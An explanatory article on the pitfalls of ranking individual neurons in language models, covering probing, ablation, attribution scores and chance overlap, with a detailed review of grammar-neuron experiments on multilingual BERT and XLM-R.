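# Pitfalls of analysing individual neurons in language models

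## What a neuron is and how neurons are ranked

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. As it processes a sentence, it represents each word as long lists of numbers, and researchers call one position in such a list a neuron. Neuron analysis is the part of interpretability research that tries to explain what a model does through its neurons. A typical study picks a concept or task, such as telling singular nouns from plural ones, and scores every neuron by how much it matters. It then ranks the neurons and draws conclusions from the top of the list, such as that the model stores grammatical number in the top fifty neurons, or that deleting the top ten will make it lose a fact. How reliable these conclusions are depends on which numbers the study counted as neurons, how it scored them, and how much two rankings would overlap by chance.

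*Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, a survey by Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2022), uses "neuron" for a single dimension of the output of any part of a network. By that definition, one layer of BERT-base, a Google model from 2018, has 768 neurons, and a single attention head inside the layer has 64. Other researchers use the word much more narrowly because of how a layer works.

### One word through one layer

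A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, processes the word "parents" in "The parents are" by first looking up its vector in a table. In BERT-base, this vector is 768 numbers long. It then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from the other words of the sentence, and a feed-forward block, usually called the MLP (for multilayer perceptron), which works on each word separately. Each block adds its result to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream and describe it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. A hidden dimension is one coordinate of this sum at a given layer.

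The MLP has numbers of its own. For a GPT-style model, and leaving the attention block aside, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, write the step as

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + W_{\text{proj}}\,\sigma\!\left(W_{\text{fc}}\,\gamma(h^{(\ell-1)}) + b_{\text{fc}}\right) + b_{\text{proj}}$$

Here $h$ is the word's vector before and after layer $\ell$, and $\gamma$ rescales it. The matrix $W_{\text{fc}}$ maps the rescaled vector to a longer one, typically four times as long, so a stream of 768 dimensions gives 3,072 numbers inside the MLP. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ then changes each number separately, for instance by pushing negative values towards zero. The outputs of $\sigma$ are the MLP neurons. $W_{\text{proj}}$ maps them back to a vector of 768 numbers, the MLP output, which is added to the stream. Each MLP neuron corresponds to one column of $W_{\text{proj}}$.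 When the neuron has the value 2, the MLP adds twice that column to the word's vector.

Llama and many other recent models use a gated MLP, which computes two stretched lists and multiplies them entry by entry to give $\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x) \odot W_{\text{up}}x$, where SiLU is a smooth nonlinearity. This product replaces $\sigma(\dots)$ in the formula above, and its entries are the MLP neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) call them MLP activations to distinguish them from MLP outputs, which are easily confused with them.

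### Which coordinates mean anything

Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions and a word's vector were (1, −1). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same vector becomes (1.41, 0). Elhage and colleagues point out that someone could rotate every matrix that puts information into the stream or takes information out of it without changing the model's behaviour. Every hidden dimension would then hold a different number, but nothing in the architecture makes the old axes better than the new ones.

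MLP neurons cannot be rotated in this way without changing the result. The nonlinearity ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) to (1.41, 0), ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so the choice of axes matters. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call such a set of coordinates a privileged basis and usually reserve the word "neuron" for its coordinates. A privileged basis encourages meaningful features to line up with single coordinates during training, but does not guarantee it. The MLP's output does not have a privileged basis, because $W_{\text{proj}}$ has mixed the neurons together.

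Real hidden dimensions are less arbitrary than this theory predicts. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 hidden dimensions, and found that 20 to 60 of those dimensions reached extreme values in a typical layer. When they randomly rotated the trained model's matrices, its loss hardly changed, so the model did not need those particular axes. They suspected Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales the update of each parameter separately. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains why with a thought experiment in which a network's parameters are rotated before training and rotated back afterwards. Plain gradient descent yields the same model as it would without the rotation, but Adam yields a different one. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) tried a variant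 of Adam that keeps its running averages in a rotated basis, and the outliers almost disappeared. When researchers rank hidden dimensions, a dimension can therefore stand out because of the training algorithm, regardless of the concept they are studying.

Even in a privileged basis, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

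A leading explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction, spread over several coordinates. The toy model in *Toy Models of Superposition* has five features and two dimensions. If all five features are active most of the time, the network gives one dimension to each of the two most important and drops the other three. If each feature is absent 90% of the time, the network keeps all five and arranges them as a pentagon, 72 degrees apart. If the features are labelled A to E in order around the pentagon and A points along the first axis, the first coordinate is 1 when A is active, 0.31 for B or E, and −0.81 for C or D. Neither coordinate belongs to a single feature. The features interfere a little, but this does little harm because they seldom occur together.

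Superposition implies polysemantic neurons, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. A model may have no more features than dimensions, yet represent them in directions that do not align with individual neurons. The training objective may also favour neurons that respond to several features. Bricken and colleagues show this with a model that has a single on-off neuron and must distinguish four equally common, mutually exclusive cases. Its average prediction loss is lower when the neuron fires for two cases (ln 2, about 0.69) than when it fires for only one (¾ ln 3, about 0.82).

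Polysemantic neurons complicate ranking because they can appear to represent only one feature. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* gives a hypothetical example of 100 neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one of romance novels. A researcher who used only source code would see what look like 100 neurons for Python features alone.

### Scores for information that is present

Ideally a study would find the best set of, say, 50 hidden dimensions out of 768, but there are roughly $10^{79}$ such sets. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, note that finding the best one is NP-hard, which makes it infeasible in practice at this size. Researchers therefore score each neuron, sort the neurons by score and take the top k, although these are not necessarily the best set of k neurons.

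The cheapest score compares averages. Let $q_n(z)$ be the average value of neuron $n$ over all words with label $z$, such as "plural". The score is the gap between averages, summed over every pair of labels:

$$r_n = \sum_{z,z'} \left|\,q_n(z) - q_n(z')\,\right|$$

One way to rank neurons is by the absolute difference between their mean activations on two classes. A neuron that averages 0.9 on plural nouns and 0.2 on singular ones scores 0.7. Antverg and Belinkov call this method Probeless because it requires no training. It scores each neuron independently and is sensitive to scale, so a noisy neuron with values in the twenties can score higher than one with small values that separates the classes perfectly. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) gives the two-class formula without the absolute value. Read literally, that formula puts a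 neuron whose activation drops on the concept at the bottom of the list instead of the top.

The other common approach trains a probe, a separate classifier that predicts the label from the model's activations. For a linear probe with weights $\theta$, training minimises

$$-\sum_w \log P_\theta\big(c_w \mid z(w)\big) + \lambda_1 \lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

where $z(w)$ is the vector of neuron values for word $w$ and $c_w$ is its correct label. The score of neuron $n$ is the size of its weight, $|\theta_n|$. The last two terms penalise large weights, and the choice between them affects the ranking. Say two neurons always hold identical values and the probe needs a total weight of 1 from the pair. The first penalty (L1) costs the same however the probe divides the weight, so one neuron may take all of it while its twin drops off the list. The second (L2) costs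 1 if one neuron takes everything and 0.5 if they share equally, so both end up with half the weight and both slide down the ranking. A probe weight, unlike a difference of means, is therefore a score for a neuron in the company of all the others.

Class means and probe weights both measure whether information is present. A high score means an outside observer could work out the label from the neuron, but the model may not use that information. Antverg and Belinkov count the failure to distinguish encoded information from used information among the field's main pitfalls.

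### Scores for information the model uses

To find out what a model uses, researchers interfere with it. They first need a number $m$ that captures the behaviour. After "The parents", Arora and colleagues take the model's raw score (its logit) for "are" and subtract its logit for "is". Ablation then fixes neuron $n$, whose normal value is $v_n$, at some constant $c$, lets the later layers recompute, and records the change:

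$$\Delta_n = m(x) - m(x;\ v_n = c)$$

Zero ablation sets $c$ to 0, while mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average activation over a dataset. Zero ablation is simpler, but some neurons are rarely near zero, and forcing them there can give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. Part of the damage then comes from these unusual inputs. Mean ablation avoids much of this problem, but its result depends on which dataset is used. Activation patching, a related method, takes the value from a contrasting prompt such as "The parent".

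Ablation measures the effect directly, and it is slow. Scoring every neuron takes one intervention per neuron per prompt, and Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized model from Meta, has about 459,000 MLP neurons. The usual shortcut is an attribution score, activation times gradient:

$$v_n \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial v_n}$$

The gradient is the rate at which $m$ changes with the neuron's activation. Multiplying it by the activation $v_n$ estimates the effect on $m$ of setting the neuron to zero, assuming the rate stays constant. If the comparison is with a second prompt instead of zero, the difference between the neuron's activations on the two prompts replaces $v_n$. One backward pass through the network, as in training, gives the scores for all neurons.

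The rate often changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the score is zero, although setting $x$ to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. *AtP* (2024) found that the gradient estimate misses parts that matter because of this kind of saturation in attention, and because positive and negative effects cancel in the gradient. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared gradient estimates with measured effects for the connections inside a model and got an $R^2$ of 0.27, so the estimates accounted for only about a quarter of the variation. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) proposes using a few exact interventions to correct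 the estimates.

Integrated gradients, the remedy of Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient along a path from a baseline value $v'_n$ to the actual value:

$$(v_n - v'_n)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial v_n}\Big|_{\,v'_n + \alpha(v_n - v'_n)}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average gradient, ½, times the distance, 2, gives 1, which is the true change. If only one neuron moves, the integral always equals the exact effect of the intervention. Doing this separately for every neuron would take too much computation, so in practice researchers move many neurons along the path together and approximate the integral with a few steps. Arora and colleagues use ten. They also count three ways that later researchers have adapted the method, which originally scored a network's inputs, to internal neurons,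 so two studies that both report "integrated gradients" may have computed different things.

Ablation and its approximations show that a neuron matters for an output, but not what the neuron represents. Sajjad and colleagues make the same point about attribution methods. For example, a neuron can change the probability of "are" relative to "is" because it tracks whether the subject is singular or plural, or because it responds to a particular word that happened to be in the test sentences.

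### Comparing two rankings

The simplest way to compare two neuron rankings is to count the neurons that appear in the top k of both. Jaccard overlap divides that count by the number of distinct neurons in the two top-k sets combined. Two top-100 sets with 50 neurons in common have a Jaccard overlap of 50/150, or about 0.33, even though half of each set is shared.

Spearman correlation uses whole rankings. With $d_i$ the difference between neuron $i$'s two ranks and $N$ the number of neurons,

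$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

which is 1 for identical orderings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Fan and colleagues point out that it does not apply directly to top-k lists, because it assumes that both lists contain the same items. On full rankings it has the opposite weakness. Take two rankings of 768 neurons that agree everywhere except that ranks 1 to 10 have changed places with ranks 11 to 20. Spearman gives 0.99997. The top-10 sets share nothing. A study that draws its conclusions from ten neurons should not take comfort in a high $\rho$.

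Some overlap comes free. Pick 100 of 768 hidden dimensions at random, then pick 100 again. Each neuron in the first set has a 100/768 chance of being in the second, so the expected overlap is

$$100 \times \frac{100}{768} \approx 13.02$$

Three random sets of 100 from 768 neurons in BERT share $100 \times (100/768)^2$, or about 1.7, on average. Antverg and Belinkov reach the same figures by counting all the possible selections. For two sets, the average overlap is 13 and the standard deviation is about 3, so an overlap of 16 is unremarkable, but 30 is well above chance. An overlap of 13 corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of 13/187, or 0.07. The overlap expected by chance falls quickly as the pool grows. Two random sets of 100 from the 14,336 MLP neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B share fewer than one neuron on average, so an overlap of 13 there would be far above chance.

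These baselines assume that every neuron is equally likely to appear in a top-100 list, which can make them too easy to beat. If a few outlier dimensions with large values appear in every list, two rankings will overlap more than chance predicts even when their concepts are unrelated. Comparing against rankings for an unrelated concept is therefore a stricter test than comparing against random draws.

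A ranking of neurons can change even when the model does not. Using different texts changes the class averages, the probe's training data and the value that mean ablation substitutes for a neuron's activation. Changing the task, or just the wrong answer that is compared with the right one, changes what counts as an effect. Another scoring method may measure whether a neuron carries information instead of whether the model uses it, or may estimate that use more crudely. When neurons are redundant, meaning that they carry the same information, one can take another's place in the ranking, and ablating them one at a time can miss both. The ranking also depends on where the measurement is made. Hidden dimensions, MLP neurons and MLP outputs are different coordinate systems, so the same computation can look concentrated in one and spread out in another.

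## Ranking grammar neurons in multilingual BERT

Between 2018 and 2020, three studies looked for grammar in the neurons of language models. In this section, a neuron is a hidden dimension unless otherwise noted. Each study ranked the neurons with a probe and then used the same probe to check the ranking. In a paper at the 2022 ICLR conference, Antverg and Belinkov found two pitfalls in this method. It doesn't separate the quality of the probe from the quality of the ranking, and it selects neurons that encode a grammatical property whether or not the model uses them for it. They worked mainly with multilingual BERT (M-BERT), which Google trained on text in about a hundred languages.

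### One probe as ranker and judge

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, trained a linear probe to predict properties such as a word's part of speech, and ranked neurons by the size of their weights in the probe. To check the ranking, they measured the trained probe's accuracy with all but the top neurons set to zero, then with all but the bottom neurons set to zero. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, applied the method to BERT and three other models. With all 9,984 of BERT's neurons (768 in each of 13 layers, counting the word embeddings), the probe predicted the right part of speech for 96.0% of words. Its accuracy was 90.2% with the top fifth of the neurons, 28.5% with a random fifth and 16.9% with the bottom fifth. The 2020 team took this as proof that the ranking was correct.

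Part of the gap follows from the set-up. The bottom neurons are those with the smallest weights, and a linear probe barely responds to an input with a tiny weight. If the probe has put all its weight on one of two identical neurons, it fails when only the other is left, although both carry the same information. Durrani and colleagues also chose the strengths of the probe's L1 and L2 penalties by maximising

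$$S = 0.5\,(A_t - A_b) - 0.5\,(A_z - A_l)$$

where $A_t$ and $A_b$ are the probe's accuracies with the top and bottom neurons, $A_z$ is its accuracy without penalties and $A_l$ its accuracy with them. The first term favours penalties that put top and bottom far apart, so a wide gap in the final test is weaker evidence than it looks.

Both groups also retrained the probe on the selected neurons alone, which is a better test. With 400 of BERT's neurons, the retrained probe reached 95.9% accuracy. But accuracy still depends on how powerful the probe is, as well as on which neurons were selected. If one method reports 95% and another 90%, the first may have ranked the neurons worse but used a more powerful probe.

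### Three ways to rank

Antverg and Belinkov compared two existing methods, which they called LINEAR and GAUSSIAN, with a new one of their own, PROBELESS.

LINEAR, the method of Dalvi and colleagues, uses a probe with a separate weight for each pair of neuron and label. For each label, it sorts the weights by absolute size and takes the top neurons that make up a small percentage of the total absolute weight. It pools these neurons across labels, then repeatedly raises the percentage and adds the new neurons until all are ranked. Antverg and Belinkov noticed that this gives every label an equal share of the places in the ranking. If ten neurons matter for one label and only two for another, the first ten places go to five neurons from each, and three unimportant neurons rank above five important ones. They therefore ranked neurons by their mean absolute weight across all labels.

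GAUSSIAN comes from Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*. Their probe assumes that the vectors of all words with one grammatical value, such as past tense, form a cloud with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. To train it, they estimate the mean $\mu_v$ and covariance $\Sigma_v$ of the cloud for each value $v$. The probability that a new word with vector $h$ has the value $v$ is then

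$$p(v \mid h) = \frac{p(v)\,\mathcal{N}(h \mid \mu_v, \Sigma_v)}{\sum_{v'} p(v')\,\mathcal{N}(h \mid \mu_{v'}, \Sigma_{v'})}$$

where $p(v)$ is how common the value is and $\mathcal{N}$ is the Gaussian density. A useful property of Gaussians is that dropping a neuron requires no retraining. To find out how the probe would do with neurons 4 and 90 alone, it is enough to delete all the other entries from the means and covariances.

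This makes a greedy search feasible. The search first tries all 768 neurons one at a time and keeps the one that gives the correct labels of held-out words the highest probability. It then tries pairing that neuron with each of the other 767, keeps the best pair, and continues adding neurons in the same way. Choosing 50 neurons takes 37,175 trials, which would be impractical if each trial meant training a new probe. Across 36 languages, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that about 35 of M-BERT's 768 neurons were enough, on average, to capture a reasonable amount of the information about a property, and that adding more brought diminishing returns.

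PROBELESS, the score from the previous section, sums the differences between class averages. With more than two labels, neurons that separate the labels differently can get the same score. For example, one neuron might have averages of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 for three genders, and another might have 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. Counting each pair of genders once, both score 1.2, although the first neuron singles out one gender and the second distinguishes all three.

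The methods also differ in the kind of information they can detect. For example, a neuron's activation might average zero for both singular and plural nouns, but stay between −1 and 1 for singulars and range from −5 to 5 for plurals. PROBELESS gives this neuron a score of zero, and a linear probe can do little with the neuron alone. GAUSSIAN can use it, because a value of 4 almost certainly means a plural.

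Researchers still rank neurons by differences between averages. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) looks for MLP neurons that are more active on grammatical sentences than on ungrammatical ones, and keeps the 5% with the highest t-statistic. A t-statistic divides the difference between two averages by its standard error, so noisy neurons with large values, which can rank at the top under PROBELESS, rank lower.

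### Two probes and seven rankings

Antverg and Belinkov gave each probe the other's ranking as well as its own, to separate the quality of a probe from that of a ranking. They used nine languages (Arabic, Bulgarian, English, Finnish, French, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Turkish) and 13 attributes, including number, gender, tense, case and part of speech. Not every attribute was available in every language. Testing the available language-attribute pairs in layers 2, 7 and 12 gave 156 configurations, such as Spanish gender in layer 2. They repeated the experiments on XLM-R, a similar multilingual model from Facebook.

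Each of the three methods supplied a ranking and its reverse, with the worst neurons first, and a random order brought the total to seven rankings. A linear probe and a Gaussian probe were trained on the top k neurons of each ranking, for k up to 150, giving 14 accuracy curves per configuration.

Each probe was significantly more accurate with a proper ranking than with a random one, and significantly more accurate with a random ranking than with a reversed one. So all three ranking methods generally place informative neurons above uninformative ones.

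When they compared different probes, the configurations fell into three groups:

- In almost half of them, every proper ranking beat the random one, and the random one beat every reversed ranking, whichever probe they used.
- In a second group, the Gaussian probe was so accurate that, beyond some number of neurons, it did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the linear probe did with its own proper ranking.
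- In the rest, the Gaussian probe soon failed, and the linear probe with a random or reversed ranking beat the Gaussian probe with its best one.

So in about half the configurations, a researcher comparing methods in the usual way could have concluded that a list of the worst neurons was better than a list of the best. XLM-R gave very similar results, and most configurations fell into the same group in both models.

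The Gaussian probe's failures come from its assumption that informative neurons follow a Gaussian distribution. In some configurations few or none do, and the probe then fits the wrong shape to the data. Its accuracy could fall as it received more neurons, sometimes below what it would get by always guessing the most common label. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues had already warned of this weakness.

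Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, showed how severe the problem can be. Besides accuracy, they measured the share of the uncertainty about a label that a probe removes. This is 1 for a perfect probe, 0 for one that predicts only from how common each label is, and negative for one that often gives wrong labels high probability. The Gaussian probe averaged −1.20 with random sets of 50 M-BERT neurons and −1,067 with all 768. The linear probe, trained once on all the neurons, averaged −0.18 with the sets of 50 and 0.78 with all 768. Yet the Gaussian probe tended to have the higher accuracy on these random sets. Which probe looks better therefore depends on the measure, even before any neurons are ranked.

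A fairer way to compare rankings is to give them all to the same probe. The linear probe did better with GAUSSIAN's ranking than with its own when the set of neurons was small, but worse when the set was larger. PROBELESS's ranking was usually behind both. Antverg and Belinkov suggest two reasons why GAUSSIAN's ranking lost its lead. Its greedy search considers every possibility only when choosing the first neuron, so it is more likely to miss the best set as the set grows. The search also tends to pass over informative neurons that do not follow a Gaussian distribution, because adding them does not help the GAUSSIAN probe.

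### Probes that memorise words

Antverg and Belinkov attribute much of the Gaussian probe's success with poor rankings to memorisation. A word's vector identifies the word, so a probe can learn one by one that "the" is a determiner and "she" a pronoun, even if the neurons encode no general distinction between parts of speech. This helps most with function words, which come from short, closed lists and make up much of any text. The Gaussian probe won with bad rankings in most of the part-of-speech configurations.

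They measured memorisation with a test from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. A control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps it the same wherever the word occurs. "Dog" might get tag 17 out of 45, and "run" tag 3. The tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. Probe selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

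$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, a language model that predates BERT. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the larger one was far better at memorising the random tags.

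In Antverg and Belinkov's experiments, the linear probe was more selective than the Gaussian one above a certain number of neurons, in every configuration and with every ranking. Durrani and colleagues had also checked their probe for memorisation, and its selectivity for parts of speech in BERT rose from 14.5 points with all the neurons to 31.7 with the best 400. The check was reasonable, but it tests the probe, and a selective probe can still produce a poor ranking.

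Selectivity also has a weakness. In real English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that such tasks do not resemble natural language, and that the ideal model for one simply memorises each word's tag and guesses the most common tag for unknown words. A low score therefore shows that a probe could have memorised the words, but not how much of its accuracy on the real task came from doing so.

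Testing a probe on new words is more direct. In *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) split their data so that no dictionary word appeared in more than one of the training, development and test sets. Memorising the training words would therefore not help a probe on the test set.

Control tasks are still used with newer models, adapted to the shortcut a probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of thought will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis beat this control. Their AUROC,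 a measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, was higher by an average of 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen.

### From encoded to used information

Even a selective probe with a good ranking shows only that the information is present in the neurons. To find out which neurons M-BERT uses, Antverg and Belinkov moved from probing to altering the top k neurons of a ranking in one layer, for every word with the attribute in a sentence. They then ran the later layers and recorded the words the model produced.

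A changed word does not prove that the neurons handle a particular attribute, because damage to almost any information could cause an error. Antverg and Belinkov therefore measured the share of all outputs that had the correct lemma (the dictionary form of a word) but the wrong value of the attribute. If they intervened on tense and "makes" became "made", the output counted. "Make" did not count, because it is still in the present tense, and neither did "prepared", because it is a different word.

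They first tried zero ablation, which had surprisingly little effect. In most configurations they could set about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without raising the error rate. Zeroing 600 to 700 neurons caused many errors, but the model mostly produced meaningless punctuation. The choice of ranking made no clear difference, and in some configurations the reversed order worked better than the proper one. Zeroing a neuron that matters can have no effect if other neurons carry the same information.

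Their alternative was to push the neurons towards another value of the attribute. They called this translation, in the geometric sense of moving a point. To turn a feminine word into a masculine one, they changed each of the top k neurons by

$$h_n \leftarrow h_n + \alpha_n\,\big(q_n(\text{masculine}) - q_n(\text{feminine})\big)$$

where $q_n$ is the neuron's average over all words with that gender. The coefficient $\alpha_n$ is largest for the top-ranked neuron, where it equals a constant $\beta$, and falls to zero for the lowest-ranked one. They tried values of $\beta$ from 1 to 12 on separate data and settled on 8. Smaller values produced few errors of the intended kind, and larger ones produced more but also caused more unrelated damage.

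For Spanish gender in layer 2, translating the top 50 PROBELESS neurons gave the correct lemma with the wrong gender in 37% of outputs, with an overall error rate of 49%. Ablating 50 neurons from the same ranking gave the wrong gender in 0% of outputs, with an overall error rate of 1%. M-BERT was therefore using information in these neurons that ablation did not reveal.

The table gives results for layer 2 of M-BERT at the point where changing more neurons stopped helping. Each cell shows the share of outputs with the correct lemma and wrong value, followed by the number of neurons changed.

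| Attribute | LINEAR | GAUSSIAN | PROBELESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| English number | 4% (70) | 2% (60) | 6% (90) |
| English tense | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| Spanish number | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| Spanish tense | 20% (110) | 15% (140) | 27% (60) |
| Spanish gender | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| French number | 19% (110) | 9% (150) | 25% (60) |
| French tense | 10% (110) | 1% (90) | 13% (70) |
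| French gender | 17% (80) | 17% (80) | 22% (60) |

Across all three layers, PROBELESS had the highest share in 19 of 24 cases and LINEAR had the highest in the other five. GAUSSIAN, which had the best ranking for small sets in the probing experiments, never came first. Antverg and Belinkov concluded that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses but is not the same, and that PROBELESS is better at finding neurons the model uses.

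The second conclusion is weaker than the table suggests, because the test favours PROBELESS. Translation moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between its class averages, and PROBELESS ranks neurons by that same difference. For an attribute with two values, PROBELESS therefore gives the largest coefficients to the neurons that will move the most, so no other ranking of the same neurons can produce a larger total change. GAUSSIAN may pick a neuron whose spread differs between singular and plural but whose average stays the same, and translation does not move such a neuron. Some of PROBELESS's lead may therefore come from larger steps, and a fairer test would give every ranking the same total change. The rankings hardly differed under ablation, which does not use class averages.

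PROBELESS also had the highest overall error rates. In the Spanish gender example, 12% of outputs were errors of some other kind, probably because its neurons also had other functions or because the large changes did general damage. For example, if the top-ranked neuron averages 0.2 for feminine words and 0.5 for masculine ones, translation with $\beta = 8$ adds 2.4. This raises the neuron's average for feminine words to 2.6, far above the masculine average, so the later layers may receive inputs unlike any they normally see.

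PROBELESS had a smaller lead on XLM-R, coming first in 11 cases to LINEAR's eight, with five ties. For English tense in layer 7, LINEAR reached 34% and PROBELESS only 9%. Antverg and Belinkov then tried to settle the comparison using single-language models for English, Spanish and French. PROBELESS did better in most of these tests, and the interventions generally worked better than in the multilingual models. For Spanish number in layer 2, changing 30 PROBELESS neurons gave 61%, compared with 35% from 60 neurons in M-BERT. LINEAR did better on French tense in layer 2, with 36% to PROBELESS's 13%.

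The evidence about which information M-BERT uses also comes from fewer languages than the probing results. Antverg and Belinkov identified the lemma and grammatical value of each output word with spaCy, which supported only three of their nine languages: English, Spanish and French. They also did not mask any words, so the input included the word M-BERT was supposed to produce. The experiments therefore show which neurons can change a word in the input into another form of itself. M-BERT may rely on different neurons to predict the right form of a missing word from the rest of the sentence.

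Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, studied this other task. They gave M-BERT sentences such as "The doctor near the cars ___ it" and compared the probabilities of "observe" and "observes" in the blank. They then replaced one neuron's value with the value it has when the subject is "doctors", and measured the relative change in the ratio $y$ between the two probabilities:

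$$\text{effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{y_{\text{after}}}{y_{\text{before}}} - 1\right]$$

This method avoids the extreme values that translation produces because the new value comes from a real sentence. The neurons with the largest effects on agreement in English were almost entirely different from those that tracked frequent word pairs or plausible descriptions such as "red apple".

Mueller and colleagues also changed neurons in growing groups, starting with those that had the largest effects. For sentences with the verb right after the subject, the effect in M-BERT peaked when they had changed about 340 neurons, but was close to zero when they had changed all of them. Their explanation is that many neurons weakly favour the wrong verb form and cancel out the smaller number that strongly favour the right one. Changing every neuron at once would therefore hide the effect of the strong neurons.

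### The same neurons in different languages

If a few neurons represent "plural" regardless of language, they should appear in the rankings for many languages. Under PROBELESS, the top 100 neurons for number in Spanish and the top 100 in French (layer 7 of M-BERT) had 70 in common, compared with 13 expected by chance. LINEAR gave less overlap between languages, and GAUSSIAN gave almost none. So the same model can seem to have shared or separate grammar neurons, depending on the ranking method.

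GAUSSIAN's result does not show that the languages use separate neurons. Once the greedy search has chosen a neuron, a second one with the same information adds nothing, so small differences in the data can determine which of the two it picks. It may pick one for Spanish and the other for French even if both neurons encode the same information in both languages. PROBELESS scores each neuron separately, so it would list both neurons for both languages.

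PROBELESS can err in the other direction, because neurons with unusually large values can rank near the top for many unrelated attributes. This is a particular concern for XLM-R because every pair of configurations shared at least as many neurons as chance predicts, and usually more, even for different attributes. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that some XLM-R neurons encode several attributes and that the others are more redundant, but a few large-valued neurons could produce the same pattern. In M-BERT, some pairs shared fewer neurons than chance predicts, so large values are a weaker explanation for the 70 shared number neurons.

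Spanish and French are also close relatives with plenty of training text. Stańczak and colleagues studied 43 languages and 14 grammatical categories, using a different probe and comparing the top 50 neurons in the last layer. On average, two languages shared about ten of their top 50 neurons (20%), whereas two random sets of 50 from the layer's 768 would share about three. The table shows the percentage of language pairs whose overlap was statistically significant after correction for the many comparisons.

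| Category | M-BERT | XLM-R base | XLM-R large | Language pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 40% | 51% | 74% | 666 |
| Part of speech | 4% | 27% | 70% | 861 |
| Gender | 15% | 32% | 19% | 378 |
| Case | 10% | 18% | 17% | 300 |
| Tense | 8% | 23% | 12% | 325 |
| Mood | 0% | 7% | 5% | 105 |

Number, the category in the Spanish and French example, is one of the most widely shared. For tense, case and mood, most pairs of languages showed no significant overlap in any of the three models. Overlap was more common between closely related languages and between languages with more training text.

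These neurons all encode a category. Mueller and colleagues instead compared neurons that affected agreement, and found less sharing in M-BERT. They took the 30 neurons with the largest effects from all its layers. Within English, different sentence structures shared many of these neurons. Between languages, the overlap was mostly no greater than chance, even though four of the five languages studied (English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish) are related. In XGLM, a multilingual model that predicts text from left to right, they found significant overlap between languages, though most of the neurons were still specific to one language.

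In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) found more sharing between languages in attention heads. They studied verb agreement in 29 languages, using models from five families, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen. They patched one head's output at a time from one sentence into a sentence with a different subject, and measured how far this restored the right verb ending. Languages that mark person and number on the verb relied on similar heads, which attended to similar parts of the sentence. Languages without such endings were less similar to this group. English, which marks only the third person singular, was closer to the group only where its verbs change form.

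## How far six ranking methods agree

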